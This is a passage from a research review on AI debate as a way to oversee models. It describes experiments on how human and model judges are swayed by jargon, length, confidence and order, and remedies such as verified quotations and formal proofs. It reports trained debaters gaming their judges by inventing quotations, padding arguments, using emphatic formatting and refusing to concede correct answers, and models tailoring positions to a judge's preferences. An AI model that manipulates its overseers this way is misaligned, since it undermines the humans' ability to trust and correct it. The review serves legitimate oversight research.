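The main restriction is that the prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it survives the discovery that a sixth of all the studies were flawed. A proof is different, because a small doubt about each of its steps can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. For an argument like that, the protocol may reward rejecting it even if it is valid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. (Their first version defined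 stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. A version from July 2026 corrects it.)

That is a problem for the encryption debate, which is about this kind of proof. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol for the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that it did not solve the original physics examples. The difficulty had always been to accept good arguments that look obfuscated, since anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting them all. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate still needs.

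Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two models will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful, so they use only one. The model proves to a much weaker checker that it has carried out a long task correctly, including parts that depend on human judgment, and the checker verifies a small sample of those judgments. In one version, this works only if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the judgments were wrong, because a result that depended on every judgment would require checking them all. This requirement is close to the stability condition.

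Prover-estimator debate also needs well-matched debaters. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving said if the prover is a stronger or very different model, it will find arguments the estimator can't defend against. A reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always found negative-sounding claims less probable. The prover writes the claims and chooses which to pursue, so it could steer the debate towards those the judge is likely to get wrong. Irving agreed that a systematic bias in the judge could break the method and called this a big issue.

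## Tests of cue effects on judges of AI debates

Debate judges hear both sides of a case, unlike participants in most persuasion experiments, so the opponent's reply might weaken or cancel a cue's effect. Liu and colleagues tested this by rewriting one side of AI-written debates and leaving the other unchanged. Judges tended to favour the rewritten side, whether or not it was right.

### Rewriting one side

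The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges saw the debate but not the story. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The main clue against the thief, Fiona, is that pointed heels like hers left marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a clumsy colonel whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

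A language model wrote a plain version of each debate, in which both debaters set out the facts, made their accusations, and then rebutted each other. Liu and colleagues then had one side's accusation and rebuttal rewritten in one of four ways. One version put ordinary facts into legal or forensic jargon, so that a witness's mistake about the time might become a "localized temporal inconsistency". A longer version added a second reason and the facts behind it. In the "anchoring" version, the debater kept returning to one early fact and asking whether anything outweighed it. The last version relied on a fallacy, such as presenting two options as if they were the only ones.

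Each of 369 people judged one debate. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the side accusing the real culprit.

| Change to one side | Shift in verdicts towards that side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

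With only about 75 judges for each of the four changes, no single change had a statistically significant effect, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The evidence that rewriting affected verdicts comes from pooling the results for all four.

The 8.6-point shift is an average over the two speaking positions. Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker's turns were rewritten and 50% of the time when the second speaker's were, and the shift is half of that gap. But judges of the plain debates chose the first speaker 71% of the time, so rewriting seems to have helped the second speaker by about 21 points and the first speaker not at all. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 71% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and the real effect may be more similar for the two speakers.

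When asked after their verdicts whether either side had argued in a biased way, 55% of judges who had read a rewritten debate reported noticing some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the rewritten side. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Perhaps people discount a cue when they notice it, or perhaps judges who had already rejected a side were more willing to call it biased.

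The judges who identified the rewritten side were no more accurate than the others (52% versus 51%). The researchers had rewritten the correct side as often as the incorrect one, so a judge who marked a debater down for using jargon would reject a true accusation about as often as a false one.

Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the rewritten side. Experience of judging or taking part in debates made no reliable difference, nor did familiarity with the type of bias. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least, but with so many comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

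These results do not contradict the earlier finding that knowledge reduces reliance on cues. The judges rated their own expertise, and a person can read a lot of detective fiction without knowing anything that would settle who took the necklace. Liu and colleagues did not vary how well judges could evaluate the arguments.

### How much of this was a cue

Jargon is the only one of the four changes that clearly fits the definition of a cue. The longer version gave judges more evidence as well as more words. One judge found a longer case against the colonel more persuasive because it mentioned his large pockets. The pockets were probably part of the added material, since the researchers' notes list them under the second reason for accusing him. The judge was wrong, but she was responding to an argument. The fallacies tested whether judges notice bad reasoning, which readers in the Nijmegen experiment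 rarely did.

Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six language models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. The rewritten debates are therefore not a fair sample of jargon or extra length, which may ordinarily have a smaller effect on people. But a debater in training would also keep whatever worked, so the selection makes the experiment closer to the situation that worries developers. The experiment does not show that debaters would learn these tactics by themselves, because the researchers told the model which ones to use.

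A more serious limitation is that the opponent's turns stayed the same as in the plain debate, so it could not respond to the rewriting by asking what a technical phrase meant or pointing out a false choice. The 8.6 points measure how much a tactic gains when the other side argues against the accusation but ignores the tactic. A good opponent might reduce that gain, and might also use the same tactic itself.

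Judges were also right only 51% to 52% of the time in both the plain and the rewritten debates, so their accuracy had little room to fall. In the necklace story, people who based their verdict on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while the others were right in only 4 of 16. But across all the stories, judges who cited physical evidence in rewritten debates sided with the rewritten debater 69% of the time. Their explanations were about physical details such as carpets and pockets, so they would not have revealed any influence from the wording.

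Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the correct side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. The second pair of stories may have been harder to judge, and four stories are too few to tell which explanation is right.

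### Debates that made judges more accurate

The detective debates show that presentation can change verdicts, but other experiments have found that debate makes people's judgments more accurate. Carro and colleagues asked 92 non-experts to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With so few people, the final figure is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

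Something in the debates favoured the correct answer. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 19 (about 35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer (about 11%) abandoned it. Because the judges began below 50% accuracy, some improvement could have come from losing faith in their first answer and guessing, but that doesn't fit the pattern of switches very well.

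Judges may have relied on facts they recognised. Carro and colleagues told them not to look anything up, so they had only the debaters' word and their own memory. In one debate about US policy in the 1970s, the debater with the right answer described Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. Its opponent maintained that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, a claim that any judge who remembered Concorde could check from memory.

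Carro and colleagues made the wrong side's job harder by requiring it to defend each false statement as part of a broader false claim. The rule was meant to stop the debaters from drifting towards the same position. A debater free to choose its own arguments would not have denied that Concorde existed. The judge in the encryption debate can't check step 11 against memory the way a judge can check whether Concorde existed.

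The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides and was told to use no more than 100 words per turn, so neither side could gain much from length. But the researchers did not vary tone or any other cue. If the debater with the right answer sounded surer because it had more facts to state, some judges could have chosen the right answer by the peripheral route.

Confidence also predicted accuracy better than in the detective debates. In a larger sample that included judges who would later discuss the case, 61% were right after reading the debate, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Judges may have better reason to be confident when they recognise a fact than when they find a story about a suspect plausible. In consultancy, by contrast, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy fell from 51% to 49%.

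Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a subject on which judges already had strong opinions. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. Two copies of GPT-4o debated factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions.

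Here the debaters chose citations from a collection of reliable and misleading web pages. The judge could question the debaters but could not consult the pages. A single AI consultant with such citations was very persuasive. In 140 consultancy sessions, the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge ended up wrong in about half of them.

Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the debaters' tactics. Under both models' classifications, debaters presented conflicting evidence in about two thirds of cases and rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories. Presenting evidence resembles the central route, but a citation that a judge can't open is also a peripheral cue. Debate may have helped partly by giving both sides citations, so that merely having them no longer favoured either answer.

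The comparison between debate and consultancy is weakened by how the judges were chosen. All 68 judges took part in consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, they selected the judges who were more likely to elaborate. This selection cannot by itself explain why these judges improved during the debates, but it could account for some of debate's advantage over consultancy.

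Judges could check the most in Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, where software verified the debaters' quotations from the hidden story. When the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, judges became more accurate, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. If judges can trust quotations, finding a better quotation is one of the best ways to persuade them, which favours the right answer. However, the debaters were early language models, and the judges lacked only access to the story.

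Debate can therefore improve accuracy overall even if cues sway some verdicts. The effect of cues on accuracy depends on which side they help. Suppose that judges would be right 70% of the time, as in the COVID-19 debates, and that a cue shifts their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. If only the wrong side uses the cue, accuracy falls to about 61%, slightly below those judges' accuracy before the debate. The two experiments used different tasks and people, so this is only an illustration, but a shift of that size could cancel even the largest gain that debate produced for Rahman and colleagues' judges.

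### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are naturally less convincing when they argue for answers they do not accept. Such a difference would give debate some protection against cues. The researchers asked four models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, repeating and rewording the questions to find 145 on which each model gave a consistent answer. They treated that answer as the model's belief. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their own positions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

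All four models won more often when they argued for the position they held. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, without being told which position the model held, it rated those against the model's position as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. If both results hold, the qualities that make a single argument rate well are not the ones that win debates.

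The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation. When the debaters argued simultaneously, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which model defended it. Language models often agree about moral dilemmas, so a debater arguing for its own belief was probably arguing for the judge's belief too. The questions also had no answer key, so the experiment could not show whether arguing from belief helps judges find the truth.

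Carro and colleagues also described to models a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's own view, then let the models choose which position to defend. The models often switched to the position the judge would prefer, but they rarely abandoned their own without the description. A debater that can choose its position may therefore start adapting to the judge before it starts arguing.

### Language models as judges

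Developers would often use a model as the judge, because training requires far more verdicts than people can give. Such judges can react differently from one another, as the six models that Liu and colleagues used to screen their debates did. For each model, the published verdicts show how often it switched sides in 32 debates where the rewriting favoured the side it had rejected in the plain version.

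| Model judge | Switches to the rewritten side, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 |

These counts exaggerate how easily the models were swayed, since the screening discarded any debate in which a model switched the other way. Some of the switches may also have been random. Google's and Anthropic's larger models switched less often than their smaller ones, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched more often than GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict every time in two of the stories and never in a third, so how close it found the case may have mattered more than how capable it was. Jargon, length, anchoring and fallacies each caused 23 to 26 switches.

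Newer models have replaced most of these and might do better, but a more capable judge may not rely less on cues. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which larger models and models trained to reason were harder to persuade. Such models might be ignoring cues, or they might be resisting good arguments as well.

To tell the central route from the peripheral one, researchers have to vary an argument's content separately from its style. Suttle and Lillis do this in law, comparing how legal content and rhetorical form influence AI judges. They use 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and the real judges disagreed in every case. Models of varying skill write arguments for both sides, and other models decide the cases. The design also indirectly tests the effect of the judges'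 ability. Models probably know less about Irish law than American law, so if lack of knowledge makes them rely on advocates, they should be easier to sway in Irish cases.

Because these cases have no agreed answer, a model that sides with the better advocate may be showing either good judgement or gullibility, so debate designers also need questions with known answers. When model judges were tested on the technology questions that Carro and colleagues gave to people, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Gemma changed many correct answers to wrong ones, but the experiment cannot show whether cues or misleading arguments were responsible.

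The same researchers found a possible consensus effect. They put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and let them discuss a debate after reading it. Outnumbered copies changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. In panels of identical models, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (26% against 18%). Agreement may have acted as a cue, but two judges also offer more arguments than one.

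Some parts of the elaboration likelihood model apply to AI judges better than others. Ability carries over fairly easily, since some AI models know more and reason better than others. Letting an AI model reason for longer before it answers is also roughly comparable to elaboration. Motivation is more doubtful. An AI model may produce more reasoning when told that a verdict is important, but that is not evidence that it cares about the outcome. The explanation of why centrally formed attitudes last depends on a person's memory, and it has no obvious counterpart in an AI model that starts each case afresh.

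The main prediction of the elaboration likelihood model can be tested on an AI judge without knowing what happens inside it. If the judge relies more on wording and less on soundness as arguments get harder for it to evaluate, its behavior is consistent with the sixth postulate. The cues that affect it may differ from those that affect people. For example, the fake remarks from a judge that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observed would probably fool few people.

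Developers testing a debate cannot simply replace human judges with a model. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o and human judges were almost equally accurate, at about 70%, but they gave the same verdict only 68% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree about 58% of the time, so the debates that misled GPT-4o overlapped only modestly with those that misled people.

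### An experiment that would test the theory

None of these experiments independently varied the soundness of the arguments, a cue and the judge's ability. A direct test would vary all three independently, and could be based on the encryption debate.

Researchers could start with short proofs that most people can check after an hour's lesson. Half the proofs would contain a flawed step, as judged by mathematicians, so that a "strong" argument would mean a sound one rather than one readers liked. Two models would debate each proof, and each debate would have two versions with the same claims in the same order. In one, the proof's defender would sound certain and its critic would hedge. In the other, they would swap tones.

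Half the judges, chosen at random, would take the lesson, and the others would spend the hour on something unrelated. Random assignment would separate knowledge from interest in the subject, which Wood and colleagues could not do. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that tone will strongly influence the untrained judges and that the soundness of the arguments will matter more to the trained ones. If tone swayed both groups equally, the model's central prediction about ability would have failed.

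Offering half of each group a bonus for correct verdicts would separate the effects of motivation and ability. The bonus should make trained judges rely more on the proof. Even if untrained judges try harder, they can't check the step, so the bonus should help them much less. It could even make tone influence them more, through biased processing.

The experiment would have to be large. In the detective debates, judges chose the first speaker 17 points more often when the rewriting favoured that speaker than when it favoured the second. If tone has an effect of that size on untrained judges and the lesson reduces it to 5 points, researchers would need about 2,200 people judging one debate each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is six times as many people as Liu and colleagues had. Researchers would need fewer people if each person judged several debates.

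Researchers should also vary how often the confident debater is right and let judges learn this from feedback. That would show whether judges use confidence sensibly or follow it out of habit.

With the wording fixed in advance, the critic could not respond to the defender's tone, a weakness the detective debates also had. A second stage could let the debaters answer each other freely and train them on the judges' verdicts. If, during training, the defender sounded more and more certain about flawed proofs and untrained judges accepted them more often, the experiment would show debaters learning to exploit the peripheral route.

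## Ways to bring the judge back to the arguments

A developer who finds that judges follow a confident tone can help them check the arguments, give them more reason to do so, remove the tone, or change how they reach a verdict. For some questions, a machine can check the answer instead. Much of the evidence on these remedies comes from AI judges, or from people checking one model's answers with no opposing debater.

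### Helping the judge check claims

When the judge cannot see a text, software can check a debater's quotations and label them as verified or unverified, but this helps only if the judge pays attention to the labels. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge at first believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. After they explained the labels more explicitly, the judge used them as a cue, and its accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were unverified and low when the right side's were. The cue is a good one because software applies it and a debater cannot get it by writing well. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues told their judges to distrust even text in ordinary quotation marks unless the software had verified it.

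Verification would also catch made-up quotations. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic against a weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking, and the judge was easily swayed. But a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, and the encryption judge already has the whole proof in front of her.

In a 2026 experiment, letting the judge check a few facts made its verdicts worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, debated 106 questions about invented countries, three times each. Only the debaters had the page-long descriptions of these countries. The judge could ask another model whether a description supported a claim, which answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was the same model as the debaters, and the other was much smaller.

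| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong verdicts, larger judge | Wrong verdicts, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The last row comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others. Some of the smaller judge's differences could also be due to chance, but the larger judge clearly did worse with one or two questions than with none.

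The two judges usually went wrong for different reasons. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, it asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checking model answered "no". For example, one description mentioned that a government had paid a penalty, but not whether anyone had disputed it. When the judge asked whether the text said the government had paid "without dispute", the checker answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

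In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then took it as a cue to trust that debater's whole case. The encryption judge could make the same mistake by confirming that A quoted step 9 correctly and then taking A's word about step 11.

A judge who can check only a few claims therefore needs to check the ones that decide the dispute. The debaters usually know better than she does which those are, so it makes sense to have them narrow the dispute. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose rules for this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. One debater splits its claim into smaller ones. The critic then either picks one of these for the next round or shows that the argument is too fragile, meaning that a small error in the parts could overturn the whole. The judge decides only the last small claim.

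Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the debater says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the debater says only 50 papers support the claim, there may be just one error, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the proposed rules, the critic could have the 50-paper argument thrown out.

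If the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim in each round, it has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of still being on a false claim after d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this lower bound is one in 64, so the debate has to be run many times. If an argument splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, checking every branch would mean checking about 970,000 claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts.

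Like prover-estimator debate, the method needs arguments that survive small errors, so it could reject the encryption proof even if the proof were valid. It also assumes that the judge gets the last small claim right.

A related paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), measures the judge's work by the smallest number of bits of the debate transcript she must inspect, and concludes that very few are enough even for complex tasks. This measure doesn't account for how hard those bits are to understand. She could still fail to understand a single line about whether the limit in step 11 is tight enough.

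Letting the judge question the debaters has helped less than one might expect. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests with an AI judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people questioned an AI model before answering factual questions. People were less likely to answer correctly when they had gone beyond one exchange, but harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this does not show that questioning does harm. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people simply gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

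An expert judge needs less help. A cryptographer might be able to check step 11 herself, though experts also rely on a source's reputation when the evidence is ambiguous. But experts are scarce, and if the debaters surpassed every cryptographer, she would be in much the same position as the lay judge.

Adding a critic can make a judge do less of its own checking. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers and the judges tended to stop working through the problems themselves. One judge had done its own checking in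 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise what the critic said instead.

With only five pairs, it is hard to say which of these two problems mattered more. But a developer can test for both before using debate by measuring whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

### Pay, time and accountability

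Paying a careless judge can make her more careful, but it can't give her the expertise she lacks. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four questions each about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, after questioning GPT-3.5. Telling half of them about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. This is a weak test of paying for correct verdicts, because the bonus, which nobody earned, depended on whether a model did better after imitating the person's questions.

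More time did not solve the problem either. In a second experiment in the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and freelancers who received no further help were right on 74%, so they would have been about as accurate if they had accepted every answer.

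Doing their own research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. That is a good reason for confidence only if their search would probably have turned up an error, and on specialised questions of law and surgery it often would not have. An opposing debater could have pointed them to the contrary evidence, but the experiment did not include one. The models tested are now far out of date, but if newer models make rarer and subtler errors, those would presumably be even harder to find by searching.

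Accountability could mean requiring the judge to explain her verdict to a reviewer. This gives her a reason to be accurate if the reviewer will later learn the right answer. But if she knows what the reviewer thinks, she may shift towards that view, as Chen and colleagues' participants shifted towards their partners' views. Her written reasons also would not reliably show whether a cue had influenced her.

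### Removing or balancing the cues

A developer can give the debaters neutral labels so that the judge does not know which company built them or which answer the model would give if asked directly. Recchia and colleagues describe not knowing the model's direct answer as ideal for a judge, because people tend to look for support for an answer they already expect to be right.

Their first experiment also shows a drawback of hiding the model's answers. GPT-3.5 was right on 75% of the questions when the researchers asked it directly, while the people who questioned it were right on only 71%. Those people would have done better by accepting its answers, so hiding the answers would have removed their best evidence. A developer may still want to hide them, because oversight is meant to find the model's mistakes and a judge who always agrees with the model can't do that.

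The same trade-off applies to tone. In the earlier worked example, removing confidence while it was still informative would have lowered the judge's accuracy by ten points. Once the cue is no better than chance, removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. Developers can estimate how informative a cue is by running debates on questions with known answers, but they would need to repeat this as training goes on.

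Length is the cue that has been tested most clearly. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained debaters without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped critics from explaining subtle errors properly. Blocking one cue can also make another more valuable to a debater, as when the critic limited to 150 words began using bold text and emphatic language instead.

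Asking the debaters to be fair did not work. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it was rewarded for winning.

A third model could rewrite both sides in the same plain style, removing both the bold text and A's air of certainty. The rewriter would need to understand the argument, though. Otherwise it might change B's "appears to fail in some cases" to "fails", a claim B never made, or soften A's "always holds", which B could have disproved. Making the debaters follow a format is also risky. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues required a solver working without a critic to write its solutions in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format distracted it from the mathematics.

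Speaking order is easier to deal with. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and prepared every debate in both orders. They avoided turn-taking because it had favoured the second speaker in their earlier work with an AI judge. People favoured the first speaker in Liu and colleagues' plain detective debates, so a developer cannot correct for order by assuming that the same speaking position always has the advantage.

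A developer can have an AI judge read the debate in both orders and count it as a draw if the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing the order of two answers changed a very small model's verdict 32% of the time and stronger models' verdicts 12% to 15% of the time. A human judge would remember the first reading, so the developer has to show each order to different people. This cancels the advantage of position on average but does not remove it from individual verdicts.

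### Changing how the judge decides

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce confirmation bias. Before questioning GPT-3.5, half the participants read its arguments for each of the two possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but there was no reliable overall benefit. Reading both sides made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, but the probabilities they gave were slightly less accurate overall than those of the other group.

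The second experiment tested something closer to a checklist. Half the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the questions. In the first of two groups of recruits, the questions seemed to make people slightly less accurate. Experts who reviewed the questions for problems GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many of the others took time to research and produced nothing useful.

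A checklist for debate could use more general questions. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they give a verdict. They cite work on courtroom judges in which similar procedures made decisions more consistent, but they did not test the idea on debates. More consistent verdicts are also not necessarily more accurate, since a checklist would lead judges to agree on the wrong verdict if they all marked A's reply about step 11 as "answered" because it sounds like an answer.

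Warning judges about rhetorical tricks can also hurt the honest debater, because a judge who learns to distrust jargon will distrust it from either side. Few judges in Liu and colleagues' study could tell which side the researchers had rewritten. Those who could were less likely to choose that side, which helps only when that side is wrong. A more useful instruction would tell judges how to respond, such as by asking what an unfamiliar phrase adds to the argument.

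Another proposal is for the judge to rate each claim separately before choosing a winner. Researchers could then tell whether a cue makes her worse at recognising true claims or just more willing to believe everything. A standard measure of the first is

d′ = z(share of true claims she accepts) − z(share of false claims she accepts),

where z converts a percentage into its position on a normal curve. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.1. If jargon leads her to accept 90% and 57%, her d′ is still about 1.1. She has become more trusting, but no worse at telling the two apart.

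Separate ratings are harder to turn into a verdict. If an argument needs all 30 of its claims and the judge is 95% sure of each, the chance that they are all true is only 21%, assuming the errors are independent. She also needs to know which claims matter, and the smaller judge in the fact-checking experiment got this wrong.

Developers can also combine several judges. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and gave more weight to the more confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Simple majority votes reached 62.5%. Discussing the debate first did not improve individual accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63%.

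Voting removes errors that differ from judge to judge, but it strengthens the ones they share. Seven independent judges who are each right 45% of the time reach the right majority verdict only 39% of the time. AI judges share many errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of about 0.7 between the errors of repeated verdicts from stronger models, and above 0.9 for a weaker model family. By a common approximation, n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so seven with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3. Mixing different models also helped less than independent errors would. But mixing models can still be worthwhile. In Carro and colleagues' study, panels of seven judges drawn from five models became more accurate after discussion (58% to 64%), while panels of seven copies of one model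 did not.

### When a machine can check the answer

A program that can check whether an answer is right usually makes a better judge than a debate does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model on mathematics problems. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% when a weaker model judged its solutions without help, 74.7% when a critic argued against them, and 77.3% when a program compared its answers with the correct ones. Debate also kept accuracy from collapsing later in training, which is valuable where no answer key exists.

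A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which is useful because comparing final answers does not work for proofs. The statement and every step have to be explicit, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Length, fluency and the author's reputation do not affect the check.

A sign error is easy to miss in a long, well-written argument, but a program that checks formal proofs would reject a step that depended on it. If the error were in the statement being proved, however, the program would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the paper claims and whether its definitions and assumptions are reasonable.

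A formal version of the encryption proof would settle whether step 14 follows without A or B having to persuade anyone. It would not settle whether the method is secure in practice. For example, the theorem might cover only randomly chosen keys, so an attacker who can influence the key could break the encryption even if the proof is flawless. The debaters could argue about practical security instead. Rather than thousands of steps, the judge would have to understand one statement and its definitions, although she might still need a cryptographer's help to see what they leave out.

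Most disputed questions cannot be put in this form. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent doing a social science research project. The agent has to make many choices that have more than one reasonable answer, and to follow unwritten rules. It might calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups of people and report only the most surprising one. A program could confirm that this statistic was calculated correctly, but someone would still have to notice that the agent had picked it from hundreds.
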